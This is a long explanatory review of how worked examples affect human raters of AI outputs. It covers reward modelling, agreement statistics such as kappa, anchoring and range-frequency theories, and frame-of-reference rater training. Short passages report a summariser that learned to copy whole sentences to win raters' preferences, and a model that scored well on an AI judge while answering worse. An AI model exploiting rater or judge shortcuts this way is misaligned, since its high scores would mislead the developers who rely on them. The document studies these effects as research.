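# Worked Reference Examples for Human Raters of AI Outputs: Consistency, Accuracy and Anchoring Bias

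## How people rate AI outputs and what worked examples can change

Companies that build chatbots, summarisers and other AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A rater (also called a labeller or annotator) reads a prompt and one or more outputs, then records a judgment. Developers use these judgments to train a system toward outputs that people rate highly, and later to test whether a new version is better than an old one. Before they start, raters often study worked examples, which are cases that experts have already scored, usually with the reason for each score.

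Worked examples are meant to give raters a common standard, but they may also bias them. A rater who has just studied a short, blunt answer with top marks may then favour short, blunt answers, whatever the written criteria. Psychologists call the unwarranted influence of an earlier value or case anchoring bias. Few researchers have looked for either this bias or the benefits of examples in ratings of AI outputs. Most of the evidence comes from essay marking, the training of people who rate doctors and employees, data labelling, and the evaluation of machine translation. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of what raters of AI outputs do, how they receive examples, and what the usual statistics measure.

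### From a verdict to a trained model

Raters most often give a pairwise preference, which means they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a typical form with five positions, from a strong preference for A through a tie to a strong preference for B. Early work at Anthropic used eight positions, with no middle option for a tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. The winner may still be a bad answer, since it only has to beat the other one.

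Raters can also score each output alone, say from 1 to 5. Developers have tended to distrust such scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently with an absolute number. This distrust may be overdone, as separate scores produced nearly as much agreement as comparisons in a later study. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators on a graduate computing course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. Two annotators agreed on 59% of pairs when they compared the answers directly, and on 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred their preferences from separate scores. But the formats are not interchangeable, because an annotator's direct choice matched the one implied by their own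 scores only 60% of the time.

In a rubric check, the rater judges an output against a written list of criteria and score levels, marking each criterion as met or not met, or giving it a level. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the result as a weighted sum of the criterion scores. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 met-or-not-met judgements by physicians for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test set. Language models now do much of the checking, and human grades are used to evaluate them. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's medical search results, GPT-4.1 graded each summary one criterion at a time, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. The researchers used a sample of the HealthBench physicians' grades to measure how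 well a grader matched people.

People cannot rate every output that a system produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the procedure at OpenAI. They collected human choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a reward model that takes a post and a summary and returns one number, r. The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

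P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the summarising model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the summariser toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons and ran this last step for a million summaries, so a habit that raters share affects many summaries they never saw.

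### How examples reach raters

A benchmark text is a worked example that marks one point on a scoring scale; exam boards call it an anchor paper. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) gave raters of schoolchildren's writing a scale with five such texts. The average text was set at 100 and two better ones at 115 and 130, and raters scored each new text by comparing it with the five. Stiennon and colleagues combined benchmark texts with a rubric. Their instructions described what earns a 1, a 4 and a 7, then showed several summaries with the researchers' own scores and explanations. A verbal description such as "mistakes or confusing phrasing" doesn't specify how many mistakes, but an example shows how many. However, an example also has a length, a topic and a tone, and raters have to work out which of its features earned the score.

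Practice items with feedback teach raters by correcting them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 annotators compare long research reports written by AI. Each annotator first judged 20 practice pairs, had to match the researchers' agreed answers on at least 80% of them, and then went through a debriefing. Pairs from the same set made up 5% of every later batch, and anyone who fell below 80% on them stopped work and retrained. Lv and colleagues said they wanted to align how annotators read the criteria without imposing one correct taste, but this is hard to do when annotators must match the researchers' own choices to pass.

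Training with a pass mark filters raters as well as teaching them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the researchers selected labellers with a screening test and then trained them, so high agreement afterwards could come from either step. Some teams use no pass mark. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), the raters of AI-written insights about charts looked through representative examples, then worked through a pilot set together, discussing each criterion until they agreed on how to score it.

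Software can also pick examples to suit each item. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to highlight the phrases in medical abstracts that name a trial's participants, treatments and outcomes. For each sentence, a program searched 1,636 sentences that experts had already labelled and displayed the three closest in meaning. For example, a worker labelling a sentence about adverse events that did not differ between groups saw how an expert had highlighted "There were no serious adverse events." The program sometimes chose unhelpful examples. For a sentence about patients with no hospital admission during the study, it displayed one about the timing of referrals.

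A reference answer, unlike a worked example, is an accepted answer to the same item the rater is judging, and it appears beside the output on the screen. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016), judges read a machine translation next to a professional one and estimated how much of the professional version's meaning it conveyed. Professionals translate the same sentence in very different ways. The four professional versions in that study had an average similarity of 0.33 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. Some studies use reference material less directly. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators saw retrieved notes beside the answers they were scoring. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators drew on a reference answer to write the rubric that people later used to verify preferences.

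How widely a bad example can distort ratings depends on how it reaches raters. A misleading benchmark text or practice item can affect every rater on every item. A retrieved case affects the items that resemble it, and a reference answer affects everyone who rates the one item it accompanies. Theories of judgement also predict that each type of example will influence ratings in a different way.

### Agreement and accuracy

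Agreement is the extent to which raters give the same scores to the same items. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters score the same. Even one person rating the same items twice does not agree with themselves 100% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 pairwise choices three days later, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time.

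Percent agreement flatters raters when one label dominates. HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who each said "met" at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%, of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Borgohain and Mariathas provide a case with the parts on view, although the raters were three language models that sorted rubric criteria into types. Observed agreement was 0.80 and expected agreement 0.65, so kappa was 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. (With three raters they used Fleiss' kappa, an extension of the same idea.)

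Comparing agreement figures across studies is risky because only some are corrected for chance. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on rating AI-generated video, supports yes-or-no checklists by contrasting about 89% agreement for checklists in one dataset with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 for graded scores in another. Kappa is corrected for chance, but the 89% is not. If 94% of the checklist answers had been "yes", for example, raters answering at random in that proportion would also have agreed about 89% of the time.

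On a scale with ordered levels, measured agreement also depends on how near misses are treated. Weighted kappa gives them partial credit. For Fomicheva and Specia's judges who had the same reference translation, a single set of judgements gave a standard kappa of 0.197, a weighted kappa of 0.373, and a kappa of 0.662 when ratings one level apart counted as agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of raters, missing data and ordered scales. The formula is α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance, each weighted by the distance between scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev used it when they pooled four labels per item, because Cohen's kappa compares only two raters and Fleiss' kappa is a poor fit for ordered scores.

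The intraclass correlation splits the variance of the ratings by source. In its usual form it is the share that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance here is severity, the tendency of one person to score low or high across the board. Some versions leave it out of the denominator, so a uniformly harsh rater does no harm to the result. The same arithmetic can show where disagreement comes from. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench's grades to which physician was grading, 15.8% to which criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. That remainder mixes real differences between answers with differences in how physicians saw a particular answer. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, but training that only evened out leniency would do little to reduce that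 disagreement, because which physician was grading accounted for so little of the variance.

Accuracy is how close ratings come to the criterion, the score that researchers treat as correct. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is the share that match the criterion; for graded ratings, it may be the average distance from it. An expert panel usually sets the criterion. For *OSReward* (2026), a test set on software agents that operate computers, three annotators independently labelled each case and wrote down their reasoning, and senior reviewers settled disputes. The work took roughly 800 hours. Panels can also be wrong. Researchers on OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, well above their usual rate, but discussion can spread a mistake as easily as remove one.

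### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Suppose that half of all outputs are acceptable, and that raters without examples each judge 80% of outputs correctly and make independent mistakes. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Each accepts half of the outputs, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36. Although this kappa looks low, a majority vote of three raters is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, because independent mistakes tend to cancel.

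If every rater now sees the same worked examples, accuracy rises to 95% on most outputs. But the low-scoring examples all happened to be brief, so every rater learns to reject brief answers, even correct ones. Correct brief answers make up 20% of all outputs, and on these the raters agree perfectly but are all wrong. On the rest they agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so overall agreement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.905 = 92.4%. Raters now accept only 31% of outputs, so chance agreement is 0.31² + 0.69² = 57.2%, and kappa is 0.82.

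| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 92.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 94.2% | 79.9% |

With examples, a single rater's accuracy falls by four percentage points and a three-rater panel's falls by ten. Adding raters widens the gap because voting removes independent mistakes but not shared error, the mistakes raters have in common. A panel with examples cannot exceed 80% accuracy, however many people vote. Using another agreement statistic would not reveal the problem, because with two labels and raters this similar, alpha and the intraclass correlation are nearly equal to kappa.

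The effect of the examples depends on how common the wrongly rejected kind of output is. If it made up less than 9.7% of outputs, the examples would make both the single rater and the panel of three more accurate. Above 15.8%, they would make both less accurate. Between those two figures, each rater would become more accurate but the panel's majority labels would become less accurate, so researchers who measured only individual accuracy would recommend the examples despite this harm.

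Ziegler and colleagues gave raters at the labelling company Scale AI written instructions to penalise inaccuracy, along with about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves. The instructions did not mention copying. Sentences copied whole from an article are usually accurate and quick to spot, so some raters apparently checked for copying as a shortcut. The 100 examples did not prevent this shortcut, but there is no sign that they caused it. A summarisation model trained on 60,000 of the raters' choices learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters from the same pool preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases, though Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to test a model with the people whose choices had trained it.

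Voting data can also show shared error. In the comparison group for *DEXA*, workers had only the ordinary instructions with a few fixed examples. When they marked trial outcomes, kappa between their majority vote and the experts was 0.352 with three votes per sentence and 0.307 with nine. Independent mistakes would have cancelled out as votes were added. Giving more weight to reliable workers raised kappa to 0.659 with nine votes, which suggests that some workers were right and the rest outvoted them.

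Random mistakes and shared mistakes have very different effects on a reward model. If raters pick the better of two outputs 80% of the time, the reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.4, in favour of the better one. More random mistakes would shrink that gap, but the better output would still get the higher reward as long as raters picked it more than half the time. If every rater picks the worse output, that output gets the higher reward, and training then steers the system away from good answers of that kind.

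### Comparisons that can settle the question

Agreement alone cannot show whether worked examples help, because kappa could rise by the same amount whether raters have learned the standard or picked up a shared quirk.

A trial that randomly assigns raters to work with or without examples can show the overall effect, provided the researchers measure accuracy as well as agreement. It cannot show whether any harm came from using examples at all or from the particular ones chosen. To test that, researchers have to give groups of raters different sets of examples, each a fair illustration of the same rubric, and have them score the same outputs. If the choice of examples does not matter, the groups' average scores should differ only by chance. Fomicheva and Specia used this design with reference answers. Four groups of judges scored the same 100 translations, each group against a different professional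 version. A difference beyond chance shows that the choice affected the scores, but not which group scored more accurately.

Both designs therefore need a criterion that does not depend on the examples. Suppose, in the calculation above, that the panel that chose the examples dislikes brief answers and also sets the criterion scores. Every wrongly rejected answer would then count as a correct rejection, and the study would report that a single rater's accuracy rose from 68% without examples to 96% with them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI judge in place of a human rater. Researchers trained a model on the judge's rubric scores, and the model's score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

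An independent criterion can come from a second panel that never saw the examples, or from facts anyone can check. Such a criterion is harder to find when the developer's own policy defines a good answer. If the policy is to reject brief answers, the raters in the calculation did not misjudge them.

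## What theories of judgement predict

Psychological theories disagree about how a worked example affects the scores that follow it. After studying an excellent example, a rater may score later outputs higher, closer to the example's own score (assimilation), or lower, because they look poor beside it (contrast). The example may instead teach the rater where one score ends and the next begins, in which case later scores should be about right whichever fairly scored example the rater saw.

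### Anchoring on a number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reported an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, called the anchor. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the anchor, then estimated it. The median estimate for African countries was 25 among participants whose anchor was 10 and 45 among those whose anchor was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the anchor's effect.

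Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move toward a sensible answer and stop too soon. The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order, and so began with larger products, gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. A rater who has just seen an example scored 6 out of 7 might likewise start near 6 and subtract too little for a weaker output, so insufficient adjustment always predicts assimilation.

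Anchoring replicates well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They tested anchoring on four quantities and measured the effect as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. It was 2.42 for the number of babies born each day in the United States, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest, 1.79 for the population of Chicago and 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample.

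But these figures do not measure bias alone. Klein and colleagues gave the anchors as facts, without asking for a comparison first. People told that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed about 11,800 feet on average, and those told that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed about 34,500. Both statements are true, and someone who knows little about mountains could reasonably treat either as a hint. Worked examples raise the same difficulty because raters are supposed to use them. A shift toward an example is a bias only if it goes further than the example justifies.

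The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. It found weaker effects, or none, for incidental numbers, which people see but do not compare with anything. A score that raters merely notice in their training material should therefore influence their ratings less than one they compare outputs with. Numbers that professionals are meant to consider can also act as anchors. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* lists prosecutors' demands and sentencing guidelines among the anchors that influence legal decisions.

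The evidence that insufficient adjustment causes anchoring is much weaker. If people move away from an anchor step by step, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people, and time limits made no detectable difference in any of them.

The response format seemed to matter. When participants typed a number, anchoring was strong. In one study they saw, for five seconds, an example answer described as another participant's, and high and low examples moved their estimates about 0.67 standard deviations apart. When participants instead chose between two answers, one correct and one closer to the anchor, Röseler and colleagues found no significant anchoring. That study had only 60 people, short of the planned 100, and its results leaned slightly toward the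 anchor, so it can't rule out a modest effect. Still, the classic evidence comes from people who produce numbers, while most raters of AI outputs choose between two answers.

### Selective accessibility

Insufficient adjustment does not easily explain why plausible anchors affect estimates, because people have no need to move away from an anchor that is already a reasonable answer. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), cite a study in which asking prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates of what a house cost. Its real listing price was $74,900. An example's score is also a plausible anchor, since the next output could always receive the same score.

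Strack and Mussweiler proposed that comparing a quantity with an anchor changes which facts come to mind, an effect called selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, people imagine that it is that long and look for facts that fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. Those facts are then easier to recall when they estimate the river's length. By the same process, a rater who asks whether an output is as good as a top-scoring example may look for the output's strengths and give them too much weight.

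The theory also predicts when an anchor will have little influence. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about either the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Some, for instance, judged whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, while others were given 25 metres. They then estimated either its height or its width. The high anchor raised estimates by 1.75 standard deviations relative to the low one when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. Knowledge about height is less useful for judging width. Similarly, an example of an accurate answer should affect ratings of accuracy more than ratings of tone.

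Contrast appears when the two objects are very different. In another study, 32 students judged whether the average winter temperature in the Antarctic was above or below an anchor of either −20°C or −50°C, and answered a similar question about philosophers' birth years. Averaged across both questions, the higher anchor raised estimates by 0.44 standard deviations when students then estimated the same quantity, but lowered them by 0.68 when they estimated a very different one, such as the winter temperature in Hawaii. Facts about the Antarctic don't describe Hawaii, so students apparently used them as a standard of comparison. Each figure compares two groups of eight people, which is weak evidence for a rule about when assimilation turns into contrast. The theory also doesn't specify how different the objects must be for contrast to occur, so researchers can fit it to almost any result unless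 they choose a threshold in advance.

Brewer (2003) found contrast only when the anchor and the rating were on the same dimension, and only for the first of several objects that people rated. If worked examples have the same effect, contrast may distort only the rating of the first output in a batch.

Later tests have gone against the theory's central claim. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using an established test of selective accessibility and a fifth using another method. None produced evidence for the theory, though Harris and colleagues still described anchoring itself as robust. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then named another member of the same category. The theory predicts that high anchors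 will bring high-valued members to mind, but high anchors did not do this. Anchoring is therefore a well-established effect without a settled explanation, as Weber and Röseler (2025) also conclude. The theory's predictions about similar and dissimilar examples are still worth testing, despite the evidence against the mechanism behind them.

### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people judge an item by its place among the cases they have seen. His range-frequency model combines two measures of that place:

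J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement, from 0 for the bottom of the rating scale to 1 for the top. R is the item's position in the range, which is its distance above the lowest case divided by the distance between the lowest and highest cases. F is the item's rank, expressed as the share of cases below it. The weight w sets how much range counts relative to rank.

For example, suppose an output has a true quality of 60 out of 100 and w is 0.5. If one rater has seen examples at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, the output is 40 points above the lowest in a range of 60, so R is 0.67. Three of the five examples are worse, so F is 0.6 and J is 0.63. If a second rater has seen examples at 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100, R, F and J are all 0.2. On a five-point scale, the first rater would give the output about 3.5 and the second about 1.8.

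| Quality of the five examples | R | F | J | Score from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| 20, 25, 30, 35, 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 3.9 |
| 20, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| 50, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.8 |

The two middle rows have the same best and worst examples as the top row, but their scores differ by more than a point because the other three examples cluster near one end. A developer who includes one very good and one very bad example can therefore still shift the score through the choice of the other examples.

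Each output a rater scores also becomes a case they have seen, which is one way order effects could arise among examiners and search assessors. Suppose one group of raters starts with the examples in the top row and another with those in the bottom row. Both groups then score outputs spread evenly over 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, without looking at the examples again. Their judgements of an output at 60 differ by 0.43 before they begin, by 0.18 after five outputs and by 0.10 after fifty. Most of the remaining difference comes from the example at 100, which still widens the range for anyone who remembers it.

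That calculation assumes accurate memory, but people's memory for such values can be distorted. In *How many calories were in those hamburgers again*, the values people recalled depended on how closely the values they had seen were spaced. The mix of cases also affects how people perceive the cases, as well as how they label them. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports experiments in which showing blue more or less often changed which colours people called blue. The mix also changed how similar the colours looked to people who were not sorting them into categories. Raters who see mostly good outputs may therefore come to perceive them differently, as well as score them by a stricter standard.

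In the model, a better output never has a lower R or F than a worse one judged against the same set of cases. Unrepresentative examples can therefore raise or lower both outputs' ratings, or bring them closer together, but they can't reverse a pairwise preference. If swapping examples does reverse raters' preferences, the cause must be something other than range and rank, such as a liking for short answers that raters picked up from the examples.

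### Learning where the boundaries are

Range and rank do not depend on the scores attached to worked examples. Suppose experts gave the example at 50 a score of 3.0 and the example at 70 a score of 3.8. A rater can then score an output at 60 halfway between these, at 3.4. With the examples in the top row of the table, the nearest neighbours are at 50, with a score of 3.0, and at 65, with a score of 3.6, which again gives 3.4. A rater who uses the scores this way should give the output the same score with either set of examples.

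The learning account of worked examples starts from the limits of verbal definitions. Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists argued in the 1970s that many everyday categories have fuzzy boundaries and no set of features that all members share. *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology* (Epstein, 1982) summarises this position. Members of such categories resemble one another in overlapping ways, as relatives do. If "helpful answer" is a category of this kind, no rubric can define it completely, and examples on either side of the boundary convey what the wording leaves vague. Frame-of-reference training depends on the same idea.

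The psychologist Donald Laming goes further, arguing that all judgement is comparison. On this view, raters who are given no worked examples still compare outputs with examples of their own, perhaps an answer they once got from another chatbot. The study that asked people to name a category member offers some support. The anchor did not affect which member they named, but people who named one with a higher value also tended to give higher estimates.

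Laming's view and Parducci's model together show how shared examples could both help and harm. If one rater's private examples match the top row of the table and another's match the bottom row, the first will give an output 3.5 and the second will give the same output 1.8. Shared examples would remove that disagreement, but if the scores attached to the examples had no influence, both raters would settle on whatever score the chosen set produced. Both would share any error in that score, so averaging their ratings would not remove it.

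Raters' private examples probably differ more on some tasks than on others. HealthBench's physicians differed little in overall leniency, perhaps because their medical training had already given them similar cases to compare with. Crowd workers rating poems or jokes would have fewer examples in common.

### Results that would separate the theories

All these theories predict that raters who study the same examples will agree more, because they share a starting point, a set of comparisons or a boundary. Higher agreement therefore cannot show which theory is right, and researchers can learn more by varying the examples.

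Varying the range of the examples gives the clearest test. One group of raters could see mostly strong examples and another an even spread, with experts scoring both sets by the same standard. When both groups then rate the same middling outputs, insufficient adjustment predicts higher scores after the strong examples, range-frequency predicts lower scores, and the learning account predicts no difference. Lower scores would not be enough to single out range-frequency, because selective accessibility also predicts contrast when outputs are far worse than the examples. Using outputs nearly as good as the strong examples would distinguish these two theories, because selective accessibility then predicts assimilation, while range-frequency still predicts lower scores than after an even spread. The test could also be repeated with the examples' scores hidden. If the groups differ only when the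 scores are hidden, raters have been using those scores to correct for the range.

Similarity is harder to interpret because selective accessibility and the learning account both predict that outputs resembling an example will get scores close to the example's. The learning account predicts this because similar outputs usually deserve similar scores. The informative cases are outputs that match an example in something irrelevant, such as length, but differ from it in quality. A rater who has learned the intended standard will score these correctly. An error could mean that the example pulled the score toward its own, or that the rater learned the wrong boundary from a set in which length and quality happened to be correlated. More varied examples would correct the wrong boundary, but they might not stop a rater's scores from drifting toward the score of the last example they looked at.

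Under any of these accounts, keeping examples in view should prolong their influence, because later outputs cannot displace them and raters do not have to rely on distorted memories. Predictions vary more for examples that raters can no longer see. Brewer's contrast effect had disappeared by the second object, whereas in an experiment by Mussweiler, a single comparison with an anchor still shifted estimates a week later. Lasting influence could therefore reflect either knowledge or bias, and only comparing ratings with criterion scores can show which.

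Written reasons matter most on the learning account. From an example marked "2, because the dosage is wrong", the rater learns that its brevity was not the problem, so reasons should reduce errors caused by irrelevant features. On the selective accessibility account, the reason directs attention to dosage, so it should strengthen the example's influence on accuracy ratings and weaken its influence on style ratings, much as a question about height had little effect on estimates of width. Insufficient adjustment and range-frequency give reasons no role, so both predict that adding reasons to the same scored examples will change nothing.

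## Trials of rater training in workplaces and medicine

Frame-of-reference training combines defined criteria, scored examples, practice and feedback in a single session. Psychologists who study workplace appraisal have tested it since the 1980s, mostly on students watching videos of managers, and medical schools later adopted it for doctors who assess trainees. Nearly all of these trials compare people who had the full training with people who had little or none, so the examples are only one possible cause of any improvement.

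### What happens in a session

The method grew out of the failure of earlier training, which warned raters about common errors such as leniency and halo (letting one overall impression influence every score). Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, cites studies in which warnings about errors made ratings less accurate. A likely reason is that some people are good at everything, and a rater on guard against halo may mark them down somewhere just to vary the scores. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of 10 studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of these supposed errors and measures of accuracy, so generous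 or uniform ratings are hardly more likely to be wrong than any others.

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative in 1981. The trainer teaches raters what each score means. This takes about 45 minutes in many of the workplace studies. Raters receive the rating scales, and the trainer reads aloud the definition of each dimension, such as leadership or sensitivity, and the description of each score level. The trainer then describes behaviour typical of different levels. For instance, a manager who opens a meeting by stating its purpose and asks the employee for ideas shows leadership.

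Next, the trainees watch a short video of someone who does well on some dimensions and badly on others. They rate it, write their ratings on a whiteboard and discuss the differences. Finally, the trainer reveals the score that experts gave on each dimension and explains which behaviour earned it. To test the training, researchers ask the trainees to rate new videos, then compare their ratings with expert scores.

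Trainees thus see two kinds of worked example. In the first, the trainer describes a behaviour and gives its level at the same time. The second is the practice video, for which trainees see the expert's score only after writing down their own. The expert's score therefore cannot anchor that rating, though it may still influence the next one.

### Cronbach's components of accuracy

Two raters' scores can be equally far from the experts' on average but wrong in different ways. The psychologist Lee Cronbach showed in 1955 how to split a rater's error into four parts, and many of these trials report each part separately. Suppose a rater and an expert panel each score two trainee doctors on two skills, from 1 to 9.

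| | History-taking | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee A | Panel 6, rater 7 | Panel 7, rater 5 |
| Trainee B | Panel 5, rater 3 | Panel 4, rater 3 |

The rater's errors are 1, −2, −2 and −1, and the average of their squares is 2.5. Write e for the error on one trainee and one skill, ē for the average of all the errors, ēᵢ for the average on trainee i, and ēⱼ for the average on skill j. The components are then:

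- Elevation: ē²
- Differential elevation: the average over trainees of (ēᵢ − ē)²
- Stereotype accuracy: the average over skills of (ēⱼ − ē)²
- Differential accuracy: the average over all scores of (e − ēᵢ − ēⱼ + ē)²

Despite the last two names, a smaller number always means a more accurate rater. The four components add up to the total of 2.5.

| Component | Where the rater differs from the panel | Squared error |
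|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The rater's overall average is 4.5 and the panel's is 5.5 | 1 |
| Differential elevation | The rater puts A 3 points above B, and the panel puts A 2 points above B | 0.25 |
| Stereotype accuracy | The rater scores history-taking 1 point above communication, and the panel scores them equally | 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy | The panel thinks A is better at communication than history-taking, and the rater thinks the reverse | 1 |

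Elevation is another name for severity. It can affect whether a trainee passes an examination, but not how trainees rank. A rater choosing the better of two AI outputs can be far too harsh and still choose correctly, if they are equally harsh on both. Feedback about a particular weakness depends more on differential accuracy.

Walter Borman later introduced another measure, also called differential accuracy. For each dimension, it correlates the rater's scores with the experts' scores across the people rated, then averages the correlations. A rater who scores everyone two points lower than the experts do still gets a perfect result.

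### The two meta-analyses

The meta-analysis *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) sorted the research into four kinds of training and four outcomes: halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy, which is how well raters notice and remember what the person did. It covered 29 studies and found frame-of-reference training the most effective way to improve rating accuracy, according to the summary in *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020). The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, as reported in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019).

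| Type of training | What it teaches | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | To avoid halo, leniency and similar patterns | Less halo and leniency |
| Performance dimension | What each dimension means | Less halo |
| Behavioural observation | To watch for and record specific behaviour | Rating accuracy 0.77, observational accuracy 0.49 |
| Frame-of-reference | A shared standard for each score | Rating accuracy 0.83 |

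An effect of 0.83 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, if accuracy follows a bell curve. Behavioural observation training, which teaches people to take careful notes and delay forming an overall impression, raised accuracy almost as much. It doesn't need scored examples, which casts doubt on the idea that they produce the benefit. But few studies have tested this training, so its effect of 0.77 is less certain than the figure for frame-of-reference training.

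*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. The estimated effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy fell to 0.50, which puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. Differences in sample size and how researchers measured accuracy may explain part of the drop. The later estimate is more reliable because it uses much more evidence, and it is still a substantial benefit for such a short session.

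The improvement also varied with the measure. Roch and colleagues found the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy and in accuracy about behaviour. Borman's measure is a correlation that ignores overall severity, so trained raters must have become better at telling strong performances from weak ones. The correlation would not have improved if the training had only pulled every score toward those of the practice video.

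Gorman's dissertation compared each rater's mental picture of good and bad performance with that of experts. Raters who had frame-of-reference training ended up with a picture closer to the experts' than raters who had a control session, and those with a closer picture gave more accurate ratings. This fits the learning account, in which examples teach raters where the boundaries between scores lie, but it does not establish that the experts had drawn those boundaries in the right places.

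### Learning the trainers' standard

Most of these trials measure accuracy by how close a rater's scores are to those of experts, and the training teaches the standard used by the same kind of experts. The control group has to guess that standard, so part of the 0.50 comes from teaching it to only one group. The expert scores can also come from only a few people. Several studies shared a pair of management videos whose expert scores came from three graduate students with about three years' experience as assessors. The students rated each video separately and then agreed on final scores.

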